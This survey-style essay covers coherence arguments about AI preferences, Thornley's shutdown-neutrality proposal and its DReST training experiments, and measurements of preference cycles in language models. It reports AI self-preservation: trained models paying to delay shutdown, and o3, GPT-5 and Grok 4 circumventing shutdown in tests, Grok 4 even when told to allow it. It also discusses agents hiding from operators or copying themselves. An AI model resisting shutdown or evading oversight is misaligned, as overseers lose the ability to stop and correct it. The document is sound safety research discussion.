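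Mr. S., by contrast, can have consistent degrees of belief. He can be 60 per cent confident that he will get a promotion and 40 per cent that he will not, update by conditionalization, and never accept a set of bets on his career that guarantees a loss. Gustafsson's money pumps would still work on him, because his preferences among the jobs form a cycle and he knows exactly which ones the department head will offer.

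## Whether advanced AI agents must have consistent preferences

The department head cannot change Mr. S.'s preferences. But the developers of an AI system can change its preferences through training, and a capable enough system might change its own. Some writers on AI safety therefore expect that nobody will be able to exploit advanced AI agents, and conclude that these agents will maximise expected utility.

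### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in two papers, from 2007 and 2008, about machines that improve themselves. He claimed that a system will lose resources for no benefit unless it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument in essays from 2015 and 2019. It usually has this form:

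1. An agent that does not behave as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI agents will behave as expected utility maximisers.

Many people who use the argument add that such agents will have goals, gather resources to achieve them, and resist attempts to shut them down. This further claim makes the argument part of the case that AI could be dangerous.

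Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument from three claims: anyone who violates one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is exploitable, advanced AI will not be exploitable, and knowing that an AI system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He rejects all three, though he thinks a weaker version of the argument might succeed.

### What the theorems prove

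People who defend the first premise often cite "coherence theorems". Thornley argued in 2023 that none of the theorems they cite supports it:

- **The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem** derives expected utility from four axioms and does not mention dominated strategies.
- **Savage's theorem** is similar, except that it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.
- **Dutch-book theorems** are about sure losses, but they restrict only degrees of belief.
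- **The complete class theorem** is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose a doctor does not know which of two diseases a patient has, and scores three treatments as follows:

| Treatment | First disease | Second disease |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
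| C | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between A and B gives an average score of 5 whichever disease the patient has, so C is dominated. C also fails to maximise expected utility whatever the probabilities, because A has a higher expected score than C if the first disease is more than 40 per cent likely, and B does if it is less than 60 per cent likely. The theorem generalises this link between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility.

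But the theorem applies only if the doctor has a score for every outcome, and the woman choosing between the law firm and the orchestra has no single score for each job. The example also assumes that a coin toss should be valued by its average score, which someone with the Allais preferences would deny.

According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness in his derivation. He treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option, but the woman's preferences leave some options unranked even though they contain no cycle.

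The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that a plain English summary need not list them all. He also offered his own small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap between possible worlds, and no series of swaps that ends where it began costs the agent money overall. Then if it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it would not pay to go from C to A. Shah acknowledged that having a price for every swap assumes completeness. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out only cycles, and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility.

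The two agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Their dispute is partly about words, but adding completeness to the first premise also requires an explanation of why an advanced agent would have complete preferences. The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences is a weak reason to expect complete ones, because an agent can avoid the pump by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down.

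Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an agent behaves. That would fit Wentworth's point that an agent may have gaps in its preferences and still act as if it had none. But Bales agrees with *Money-Pump Arguments* that violating continuity does not guarantee a loss. If an AI system considered some outcomes infinitely good, a swindler could promise it an infinite benefit for £100. The system would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 could do more good elsewhere, so violating continuity would not make it an easy target.

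A defender could drop continuity and predict only that advanced agents will have a ranked series of utility functions. This prediction is easier to support but rules out less behaviour. Or the defender could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, which Bales thinks is worth considering as long as we remember that it is an assumption.

### Whether training and competition remove inconsistency

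The second premise is a forecast. Developers work hard to make their systems competent, customers and investors abandon weaker systems, and AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If inconsistent preferences make a system less competent, each of these pressures should reduce the inconsistency.

Training by reward also pushes a system toward consistent preferences, even if no one exploits its inconsistencies. Suppose a system chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and its reward depends only on which option it ends up with. Unless all three options earn the same reward, at least one of these choices earns less than the alternative. Training on that choice will tend to reverse it and break the cycle. But the system may never face that choice in training, and the reward may depend on more than the option it gets.

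Bales doubts that these pressures would remove every inconsistency. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet their companies survive fierce competition. Elected governments also reverse their predecessors' policies. These comparisons are suggestive at most, because boards can't be retrained as AI agents can, and voting has benefits that may outweigh the occasional cycle.

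Greater intelligence may not bring greater consistency, either. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has pointed out that many animals satisfy the axioms at least approximately, while humans violate them. An agent that draws finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. More training may therefore improve a system's general judgement and still leave it with more inconsistencies than a simpler system.

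How much an AI system loses through inconsistent preferences depends on how often someone can exploit them. The exploiter has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the relevant goods. Suppose the system runs an online exchange that gives customers two silver tokens for one gold, three bronze for two silver, and one gold plus a cent for three bronze. Customers' programs could repeat this cycle thousands of times an hour, and the developers would soon notice and fix it. If the same system had cyclic preferences among three ways of arranging a warehouse, and chose between two of them once a year, perhaps nobody would ever find out.

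Satisfying the axioms does not protect a system from most forms of exploitation either. Fraudsters rely on false information, and skilled investors rely on knowing more about the market than the people they trade with. A developer protecting a trading system might therefore do better to improve its knowledge of finance than to remove the last few inconsistencies in its preferences. But someone with a copy of an AI system could question it in private until they found a cycle in its preferences, which no one can do to Mr. S.

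Full consistency also takes a lot of computation. A system that distinguishes only 100 yes-or-no facts has more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible states to consider. It could use a coarser description or approximate the best choice, but then it would only approximately maximise expected utility.

Omohundro expected machines to repair their own preferences, but Bales points out that a system might have a reason not to. Suppose it has the cyclic preferences above and designs a successor that prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. The successor might pay to get A instead of C, which the designer would consider worse than useless, because the designer prefers C to A. Any consistent successor lacks at least one of the designer's preferences, so the repair could lead to choices that the designer considers worse.

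Bales concludes that exploitation will push AI systems towards maximizing expected utility, particularly in common situations and those where exploiters are active. This forecast is reasonable but much weaker than the second premise. An AI system could be highly consistent about prices and much less consistent about rare or private decisions.

### Consistency without goals

Even if we knew that an agent maximised expected utility, we might learn nothing about what it would do. In a 2018 essay, Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises expected utility if every history in which it twitches at each moment has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. Yet the robot has no goal in the ordinary sense and does not try to gather resources.

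Redescribing the options can likewise make an agent look consistent even after it has paid for a series of trades that left it with what it started with. Bales points out that we need only say its preferences depend on the time.

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that it works once we specify which resources matter. Suppose an AI system that manages a hospital's budget spends $50,000 to save one patient in the first ward but refuses to spend $10,000 each to save five patients in the second. Moving the $50,000 to the second ward would save four more lives at the same cost. If the system is supposed to save as many lives as it can, it has pursued a dominated strategy. To avoid such waste, it must put the same price on a life in both wards.

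The reply works, but only because we first specified that the system cares about lives and money. We can then no longer excuse its choices by inventing a preference for particular wards. It also doesn't follow that the system wants a larger budget, because a system can allocate a fixed budget consistently without trying to increase it.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in 2021 that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that already values time and money, and discovers that it is wasting both, would presumably stop wasting them rather than come to prefer its own past actions. This is plausible for systems that start out with something like ordinary goals, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a system that starts out like the twitching robot.

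What an agent wants therefore matters more than whether its wants are consistent. Bales describes an agent that gains one unit of utility for every chess game it wins, whenever and wherever the game is played. This agent would have reasons to acquire computers and to keep running. An agent that cared only about finding the best move in the present game could be just as consistent and have much weaker reasons to do either. Predicting which kind of agent developers will build requires evidence about training methods and the goals they produce, and coherence arguments do not provide that evidence.

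### An agent with no preference about when it stops

If advanced agents need not have complete preferences, developers might deliberately leave gaps in those preferences. Thornley's shutdown proposal does this with preferences about how long the agent runs. He calls a possible course of events up to shutdown a trajectory, and proposes that the agent satisfy **Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories**, or POST. The agent may prefer one hour-long trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any hour-long trajectory and any two-hour trajectory.

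Suppose an agent can write a good or a bad report in two hours, or a short summary in one. If it were indifferent between the summary and each report, transitivity would make it indifferent between the two reports, and it would have no reason to write the good one. With preference gaps instead of indifference, it can prefer the good report to the bad one and still have no preference between either report and the summary.

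In practice an agent rarely knows when shutdown will happen, so it has to choose between lotteries. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a principle he calls **Neutrality**. It applies when lotteries X and Y give a positive chance to exactly the same trajectory lengths. If X is at least as good as Y given each length, and better given at least one, the agent chooses X regardless of how likely each length is.

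For example, an AI system summarising a legal case can spend some of its time writing a script that would probably keep it running longer. Its summary gets a score out of 10.

| | Stops after 60,000 steps | Stops after 110,000 steps | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not write the script | 65% chance, scores 3 | 35% chance, scores 9 | 5.10 |
| Writes the script | 25% chance, scores 1 | 75% chance, scores 7 | 5.50 |

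A system that maximised its expected score would write the script, but a neutral system would not, because writing it lowers its score by two points whenever shutdown happens. For the same reason, a neutral system would not hide from its operators, deceive them or copy itself to another computer if doing so lowered the quality of its work.

Neutrality does not determine what the system does when it can influence shutdown without taking time or effort away from its task. The protection therefore assumes that resisting shutdown always takes some time or effort, however little, away from the task.

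### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function meant to produce such gaps. They call it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent faces the same task many times in a row and can choose how long to run each time. On attempt *i* its reward is

λ<sup>*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *s*/*m*,

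where *s* is its score, *m* is the best score possible for the length it chose, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *n* is how often it has chosen that length before. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so repeating a length reduces the reward.

Suppose an agent can stop early, scoring 5 for good work or 3 for poor work, or stop late, scoring 9 or 7. Let λ be 0.9. If the agent stopped late on its first two attempts, good work on the third earns a reward of 0.9 for stopping late and about 1.11 for stopping early. Poor work earns about 0.70 for stopping late and 0.67 for stopping early. Every attempt looks the same to the agent, so it cannot alternate between the lengths. It does best by choosing each length with probability 0.5 and always doing good work.

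Dividing by *m* makes this a preference gap. If the best late score rose from 9 to 10, good work would earn the same reward, so the agent would still have no reason to favour stopping late, whereas an indifferent agent would start to prefer stopping late.

The method has two measures of success, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality here is how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, which is 1 if it splits evenly between two lengths and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose.

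Thornley and colleagues first tried DReST on very simple agents that collect coins in small grids, and these agents learned to be both neutral and useful. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In their grids, an agent can press a button that delays shutdown and gives it time to collect more coins. They trained some agents with DReST and others with an ordinary reward for coins, using the standard algorithms PPO and A2C, then tested them on new grids.

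The ordinary agents scored 0 for neutrality because they always chose the same length in each grid. The DReST agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C, about what an agent would score if it chose one length 79% of the time and another 21% of the time. They also scored higher for usefulness on the new grids, with 0.74 under either algorithm, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. The ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, so random choice may have stopped the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

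Ordinary rewards pushed the agents towards definite preferences between lengths, as one would expect from the coherence argument. But a different reward produced agents that had no such preferences and were at least as capable on new grids. In this case the pressure towards complete preferences came from the reward, which developers can change.

### Language models that can pay to keep running

An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported that two language models scored above 0.99 on neutrality and that DReST had roughly halved the probability that they would pay to influence shutdown. On October 7, 2026, the team announced that the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, put the options in random order, and let the models reason before answering.

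In the updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers trained four models on 2,048 prompts, most of which offered a choice of good or poor work at each of two shutdown times. They then gave the models new kinds of task and 500 problems like the one about the legal case. A second set of 300 problems had the same form, but influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The table compares DReST with ordinary training, in which the reward was proportional to the score.

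| Model | Neutrality: ordinary / DReST | Pays to influence shutdown: ordinary / DReST | Same, when the gain is small: ordinary / DReST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 / 0.80 | 87% / 68% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 / 0.76 | 98% / 93% | 91% / 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 / 0.65 | 86% / 66% | 76% / 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 / 0.88 | 94% / 75% | 93% / 71% |

All four models learned to vary the length they chose. A model that split its choices evenly would score only about 0.90 for neutrality, because the researchers estimated it from eight answers to each prompt. The models' usefulness also stayed at or above 0.99.

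DReST training has a real but modest effect on shutdown behavior. A neutral model would never give something up to influence shutdown, but after training all four models still did so in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The effect was larger on the small-gain problems, but the team added these after noticing that DReST worked best when little was at stake, so they are better evidence of where the method works than of how well it works overall.

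DReST might only have made the models' answers more random. Randomness would pull an 87 per cent rate towards 50 but not below it, and the rate fell below 50 for Qwen and, just barely, for Granite on the small-gain problems. The models still influenced shutdown in at least 95 per cent of answers when doing so improved their work, and in at most 8 per cent when it lowered both the quality of their work and the expected score. General randomness would have moved these figures more. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for Gemma and gpt-oss, whose rates stayed well above 50 per cent.

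None of the legal-case problems mentions that anyone wants the model to stop. A model that gives something up to keep running may only be trying to produce the best summary for its user, which is what most users would want. The tests therefore measure whether a model follows Neutrality, but we can't infer from them how often it would defy an operator.

### The price of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents perform badly whenever they could do more good by running for longer. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game, while a neutral agent chooses each game half the time and averages 50.5 points. The neutral agent still gets the maximum usefulness score, because that measure only compares it with other agents that ran for the same length of time.

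Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because he would rather keep his money whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its influence on how long it will run.

An agent that chooses at random between two lengths loses at most half its expected score. The loss can be far greater when the agent must give up points to run for longer. Suppose an agent scores 3 if it stops early and 1,000 if it stops late, and has a 1 per cent chance of stopping late. A neutral agent would refuse to give up one point in either case to raise that chance to 99 per cent, even though doing so would raise its expected score from about 13 to about 989.

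*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that its measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can be useful in that sense too, but the team has not yet tested this. People can avoid part of the loss by deciding how long the agent runs. An operator who wants the 1,000 points can extend the agent's time herself. This is harder when she does not know which tasks need more time, or when the agent has to act faster than she can respond.

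Whether this drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown. Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it keeps running to the one it expects if it stops will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad replies that a request to stop gives the agent evidence that continuing may be harmful, and that an agent that respects people's wishes will not be indifferent to ignoring such a request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to.

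This is a good reply to anyone who takes the theorem to prove that advanced AI will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is less effective against the proposal itself, which is meant as a safeguard in case training produces an agent that does not care what people want. Thorstad answers that someone must first show that such indifference is likely.

The experimental evidence he discusses is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When instructed to allow it, o3 circumvented it 2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 never did, but Grok 4 still did so 72 per cent of the time. When a team at Google DeepMind explained to three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen,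 the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions, in a task where neither stopping nor continuing harmed anyone.

Training might also fail to make neutrality robust. If neutrality is as hard to teach reliably as good values, it is not much of a safeguard. Thornley expects it to be easier because a trajectory's length, unlike good values, is simple to observe and reward correctly. The language models' partial success does not settle whether it is easier, since nobody has trained the same models on an alternative safeguard for comparison.

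A neutral agent might also create other agents that are not neutral. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a reply defending the proposal concedes that POST alone does not prevent this. It adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide its actions if hiding them only helped to delay shutdown. People who were watching would then have a fair chance of noticing.

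*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes another approach, modeling a game in which a person signals her preferences to a machine that tries to satisfy them. Each act comes with an instruction to shut down or not, and preferences about the task and about shutdown must be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities, which violate continuity, would let a designer rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of useful work, so that no prize could make the machine disobey. But a machine with that priority could behave like the hospital planner who puts lives before costs, and spend all its time making its off switch slightly more reliable, whereas a neutral agent would leave the switch alone and do its work.

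## How consistent the measured preferences of language models are

Thornley's team trained language models to have gaps in one kind of preference. Other researchers have measured the preferences that models have without such training, and asked whether a utility function can represent them. Their answers depend heavily on how they question the models.

### From forced choices to a utility function

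In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They repeated the questions with the order swapped and counted how often the model chose each outcome. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs they expected to be most informative.

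They then fitted a random-utility model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance that the model chooses X over Y is

*P*(X over Y) = Φ[(μ<sub>X</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>X</sub>² + σ<sub>Y</sub>²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at zero. If X's average is one point above Y's and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses X 84 per cent of the time.

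The fitted utilities can never form a cycle, because the model predicts that one outcome will be chosen over another more than half the time only if its average utility is higher. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes the same point about the Bradley–Terry model, a common alternative with a slightly different curve. A researcher can therefore fit utilities to any set of choices, however inconsistent. The relevant measures of consistency are how well the utilities predict the choices and how many cycles the choices contain.

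Because each pair is shown in both orders, a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome exactly half the time, so the fit will treat it as indifferent between all 500 outcomes.

### Fewer cycles in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1 per cent for the largest. It would be 25 per cent if each choice were made by tossing a coin. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

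This is good evidence that large models' answers have a structure, but many of the comparisons were easy. A model that gives any weight to human welfare will always rank a fall in global poverty above a kayak. Also, an exploiter needs only one cycle, and 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million sets of three. If 1 per cent of these were cyclic, there would still be about 200,000 cycles.

Other tasks produce more cycles. When models judged which of two long answers to a question was better, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5.

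*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the trend on twenty models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to choose between two questions and then answer the one it chose. Again the more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. But several weaker models strongly favoured one position, either first or second. Without those models the correlation was −0.60 for questions, and in a similar experiment with professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

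Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. They are right if the worry is exploitation, since an exploiter can choose the order of the options. Their reply gives less support to the claim that capable models have more consistent values, because those models may only have stopped favouring options that appear in a particular position. None of the studies in this section covers the strongest models available in late 2026, so we don't know whether the trend has continued.

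Mazeika and colleagues also used fitted utilities to work out exchange rates between goods. By their estimate, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference if someone asks directly. To get these rates they fitted a curve of the form

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

to the utility of *N* units of each good. This curve has no upper limit, so enough of one good always makes up for any amount of another. The method therefore assumes the substitutability that Georgescu-Roegen questioned. The rates are also sensitive to small errors. If two goods have the same *a*, halving the difference between their curves reduces an exchange rate of ten to about three. The direction of such a bias is more believable than its size.

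### Cycles that averages hide

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked at smaller sets of choices without averaging them. Between January and April 2026 they asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations broke seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical safety, and were grouped into six sets of seven, from severe to mild. Each model saw each set in two orders, for a total of 60 tests. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they did not have to repeat the questions.

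The models passed 36 of the 60 tests, meaning that one ranking agreed with the model's more likely answer on every pair. GPT-5.2 passed ten of its twelve tests and DeepSeek V3.2 passed nine. The models still passed only eight tests, six of them GPT-5.2's, when they had to favour the ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair. A mixture of transitive rankings, like the man's changing tastes in lunch, could explain the answers in just 13 tests.

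A pass rate of 60 per cent is far above chance, since someone tossing a coin for all 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. The test is also strict, because each set contains 35 groups of three and a single cycle is enough to fail. If 1 per cent of groups were cyclic, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of sets would fail. The result is therefore closer to that of Mazeika and colleagues than it looks.

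The effect of order is more troubling. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other, and the rest of its ranking almost reversed. A model that always chose the first option could even pass a test of transitivity if the pairs followed a fixed list, because its ranking would match the order of the list.

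When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve tests, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, although none of its separate tests did. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
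| First set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, and the cycles run in opposite directions, but in the averages A ranks above B and B above C. Birnbaum raised the same problem about people whose cycles change direction between sessions.

These results apply to models that answer without reasoning first. Wasson and colleagues had to switch off reasoning to read the probabilities, and they left out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide them. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

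### One noisy ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) investigated where the cycles come from. They had seven open models choose between every pair of items in four lists of 50: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording, the order and the labels. The choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more often than a single ranking with random noise would allow, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

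This does not quite rule out the kind of model Mazeika and colleagues fitted. Chawla and colleagues assume equal noise for every item, whereas *Utility Engineering* allows each outcome its own variance. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. Then X beats Y 99 per cent of the time but beats Z only 74 per cent of the time, which violates the strong form even though there is a single ranking. A cycle is harder to reconcile with a single ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

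Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. To test this, they fitted a mixture of up to five rankings and used it to predict choices on pairs they had left out of the fitting. The mixture usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. It helped most with sacrifices and half-lives, and little or not at all with jokes and populations.

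Some of the inconsistency in models' moral rankings may be confusion rather than competing sets of values, which models might have absorbed from the many people who wrote their training data. Several rankings also appeared for factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which is confusion about Denver. The number of rankings also varied by topic. Gemma 4 31B had one for sacrifices but about three for jokes, so it makes little sense to call a model consistent without naming the topic.

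### Whether anyone can pump a language model

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, a co-author of *AI Revealed Preferences*, argues that cycles are unavoidable. According to Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a language model chooses the likeliest words to follow a question, which is a different task from choosing the best action. Suppose its probabilities for the right ranking of three actions are:

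- **A, B, C:** 40 per cent
- **B, C, A:** 20 per cent
- **C, A, B:** 20 per cent
- **C, B, A:** 20 per cent

When asked about each pair separately, the model gives a probability of 60 per cent to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it always gives the most likely answer, its choices form a cycle. Goldstein then imagines charging it a small amount for each of these choices, which it would agree to pay every time.

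The example works, but Goldstein's claim that models are guaranteed to have such preferences is too strong. Suppose the probabilities were 40 per cent for the ranking A > B > C, 30 per cent for B > A > C and 30 per cent for A > C > B. The most likely answers would then be A over B, B over C and A over C, which form a transitive ranking. Uncertainty produces a cycle only if the rankings conflict in particular ways, as with May's majority rule. The results of Chawla and colleagues suggest that this sometimes happens, but experiments are needed to find out how often.

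Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid the problem within a conversation, because it can use its earlier answers to keep the next one consistent. The danger is therefore greatest when each decision starts a new conversation. A company whose purchasing system keeps no record of its deals could trade A for B on Monday and B for C on Tuesday, then pay to get A back on Wednesday. Keeping a record would help, much as memory helped Mr. S.

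There seems to be no published experiment that measures how much a language model loses when it is traded with around a cycle in its preferences. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) comes closest. It gives a model a problem with a clear objective and several resources, asks which resource in each pair the model would rather have, and counts the cycles in its answers. It then asks whether the model wants to change its preferences to remove a cycle. The model's reply may not predict whether it would accept the next bad trade.

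Goldstein also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system. If preference cycles become rarer as models become more capable, this defence would be weakest against the most capable systems, which are the ones people would most need to stop.

### Letting models decline to choose

Every experiment so far forced the model to pick an option. Mazeika and colleagues took the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete. But a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" has to pick one even if it has a preference gap.

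In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing an option. When the models compared abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. The models differed more in concrete dilemmas. Some small Mistral models were neutral nearly every time, while Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 usually chose an option.

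Allowing neutral answers also changed how well a model's stated values matched its choices in the dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation between the value rankings from the two tests was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral about the abstract values, presumably because only its stronger preferences remained. But when neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, since few choices were left to rank.

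This is evidence that forced choices create preferences that models would not otherwise express. It is weaker evidence of preference gaps, because "Depends" may mean that the question leaves out something relevant, and developers often train models not to take sides. Finding a gap would require improving one option slightly and checking whether the model was still neutral, which Mahajan and colleagues did not do.

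Letting people report indecision also has practical benefits. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who have several strong priorities. They find that forcing these people to choose can distort their answers, and that allowing indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn what they want.

### Gambles

Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among their outcomes, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared the fitted utility of each lottery with the expected utility of its prizes, and the average difference shrank as models became more capable. The same happened when the model had to judge the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of each possible candidate winning, weighted by the model's estimates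 of their chances.

The utilities were estimated from how reliably the model chose between outcomes, not from its attitude to risk, so this match was not guaranteed. But a model can have a small average error and still violate independence. An example is the person discussed earlier, who cares about the spread of outcomes and makes the Allais choices. On a scale from 0 to 2, she values gamble B at 0.99, although its expected utility is 1.09, and this error of 0.10 is enough to make her choose A.

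A direct test would offer a model both Allais pairs, but noise can distort the results here too. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that random choice can produce the usual Allais pattern even in someone who maximises expected utility. For example, the first pair might offer a certain $1 million or an even chance of $3 million, and the second might offer the same prizes with both chances a third smaller. The difference in expected utility is then also a third smaller, so a noisy chooser is closer to a coin toss. If she takes the safer option 80 per cent of the time in the first pair, a standard model of noise predicts 72 per cent in the second. She will then switch from safe to risky 23 per cent of the time and from risky to safe only 14 per cent, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that she violates independence.

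Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this standard model, the logit, is an exact description of how language models choose when they answer with a single token. The language model gives each answer a score and chooses it with a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. This does not make its preferences consistent, because the same gamble could get a different score in every menu. In practice, Buchanan and Foster found few cycles across menus, and the models respected dominance between gambles that differed in average and risk. Wang and colleagues reported that all the models they tested were risk-averse, though to different degrees. But economically irrelevant features also affected the choices.

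*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Llama models on five sets of gambles with six question formats. As with the moral choices, the models' answers failed to fit a mixture of transitive rankings more often than they violated weak stochastic transitivity. Only Llama 3 8B Instruct failed both tests at once.

### Budgets

Researchers have also given models money to spend and checked their purchases against the axioms of revealed preference. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) scores them with an efficiency index, which measures how far one must shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The man who spent $10 each week, when the other week's bread and wine would have cost him $8, scores 0.8.

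*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a score of 1 does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a model buys three loaves of bread and three bottles of wine when each costs $1, then two loaves and four bottles when wine costs $2 and bread still costs $1. Both bundles cost $6 at the first prices, but at the second prices the model spent $10 when the first bundle would have cost $9. These purchases contradict each other, but the index is still 1 because shrinking the first budget by a fraction of a cent removes the contradiction. Researchers who use round prices should therefore also check the axiom directly.

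According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), language models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. It adds that the theory assumes a single agent, which may not suit a system that can play many roles. *Revealed Rationality* proposes keeping the role fixed within each batch of choices. If a model instead makes some choices as a student and others as a retired banker, its choices will look inconsistent, like the combined purchases of a household with several shoppers.

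When a model chooses for somebody else, inconsistency is a reason not to rely on its judgements. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether such judgements fit a single utility measured in dollars. A model could pass this test and still misunderstand what the person wants.

### Stated preferences and behaviour

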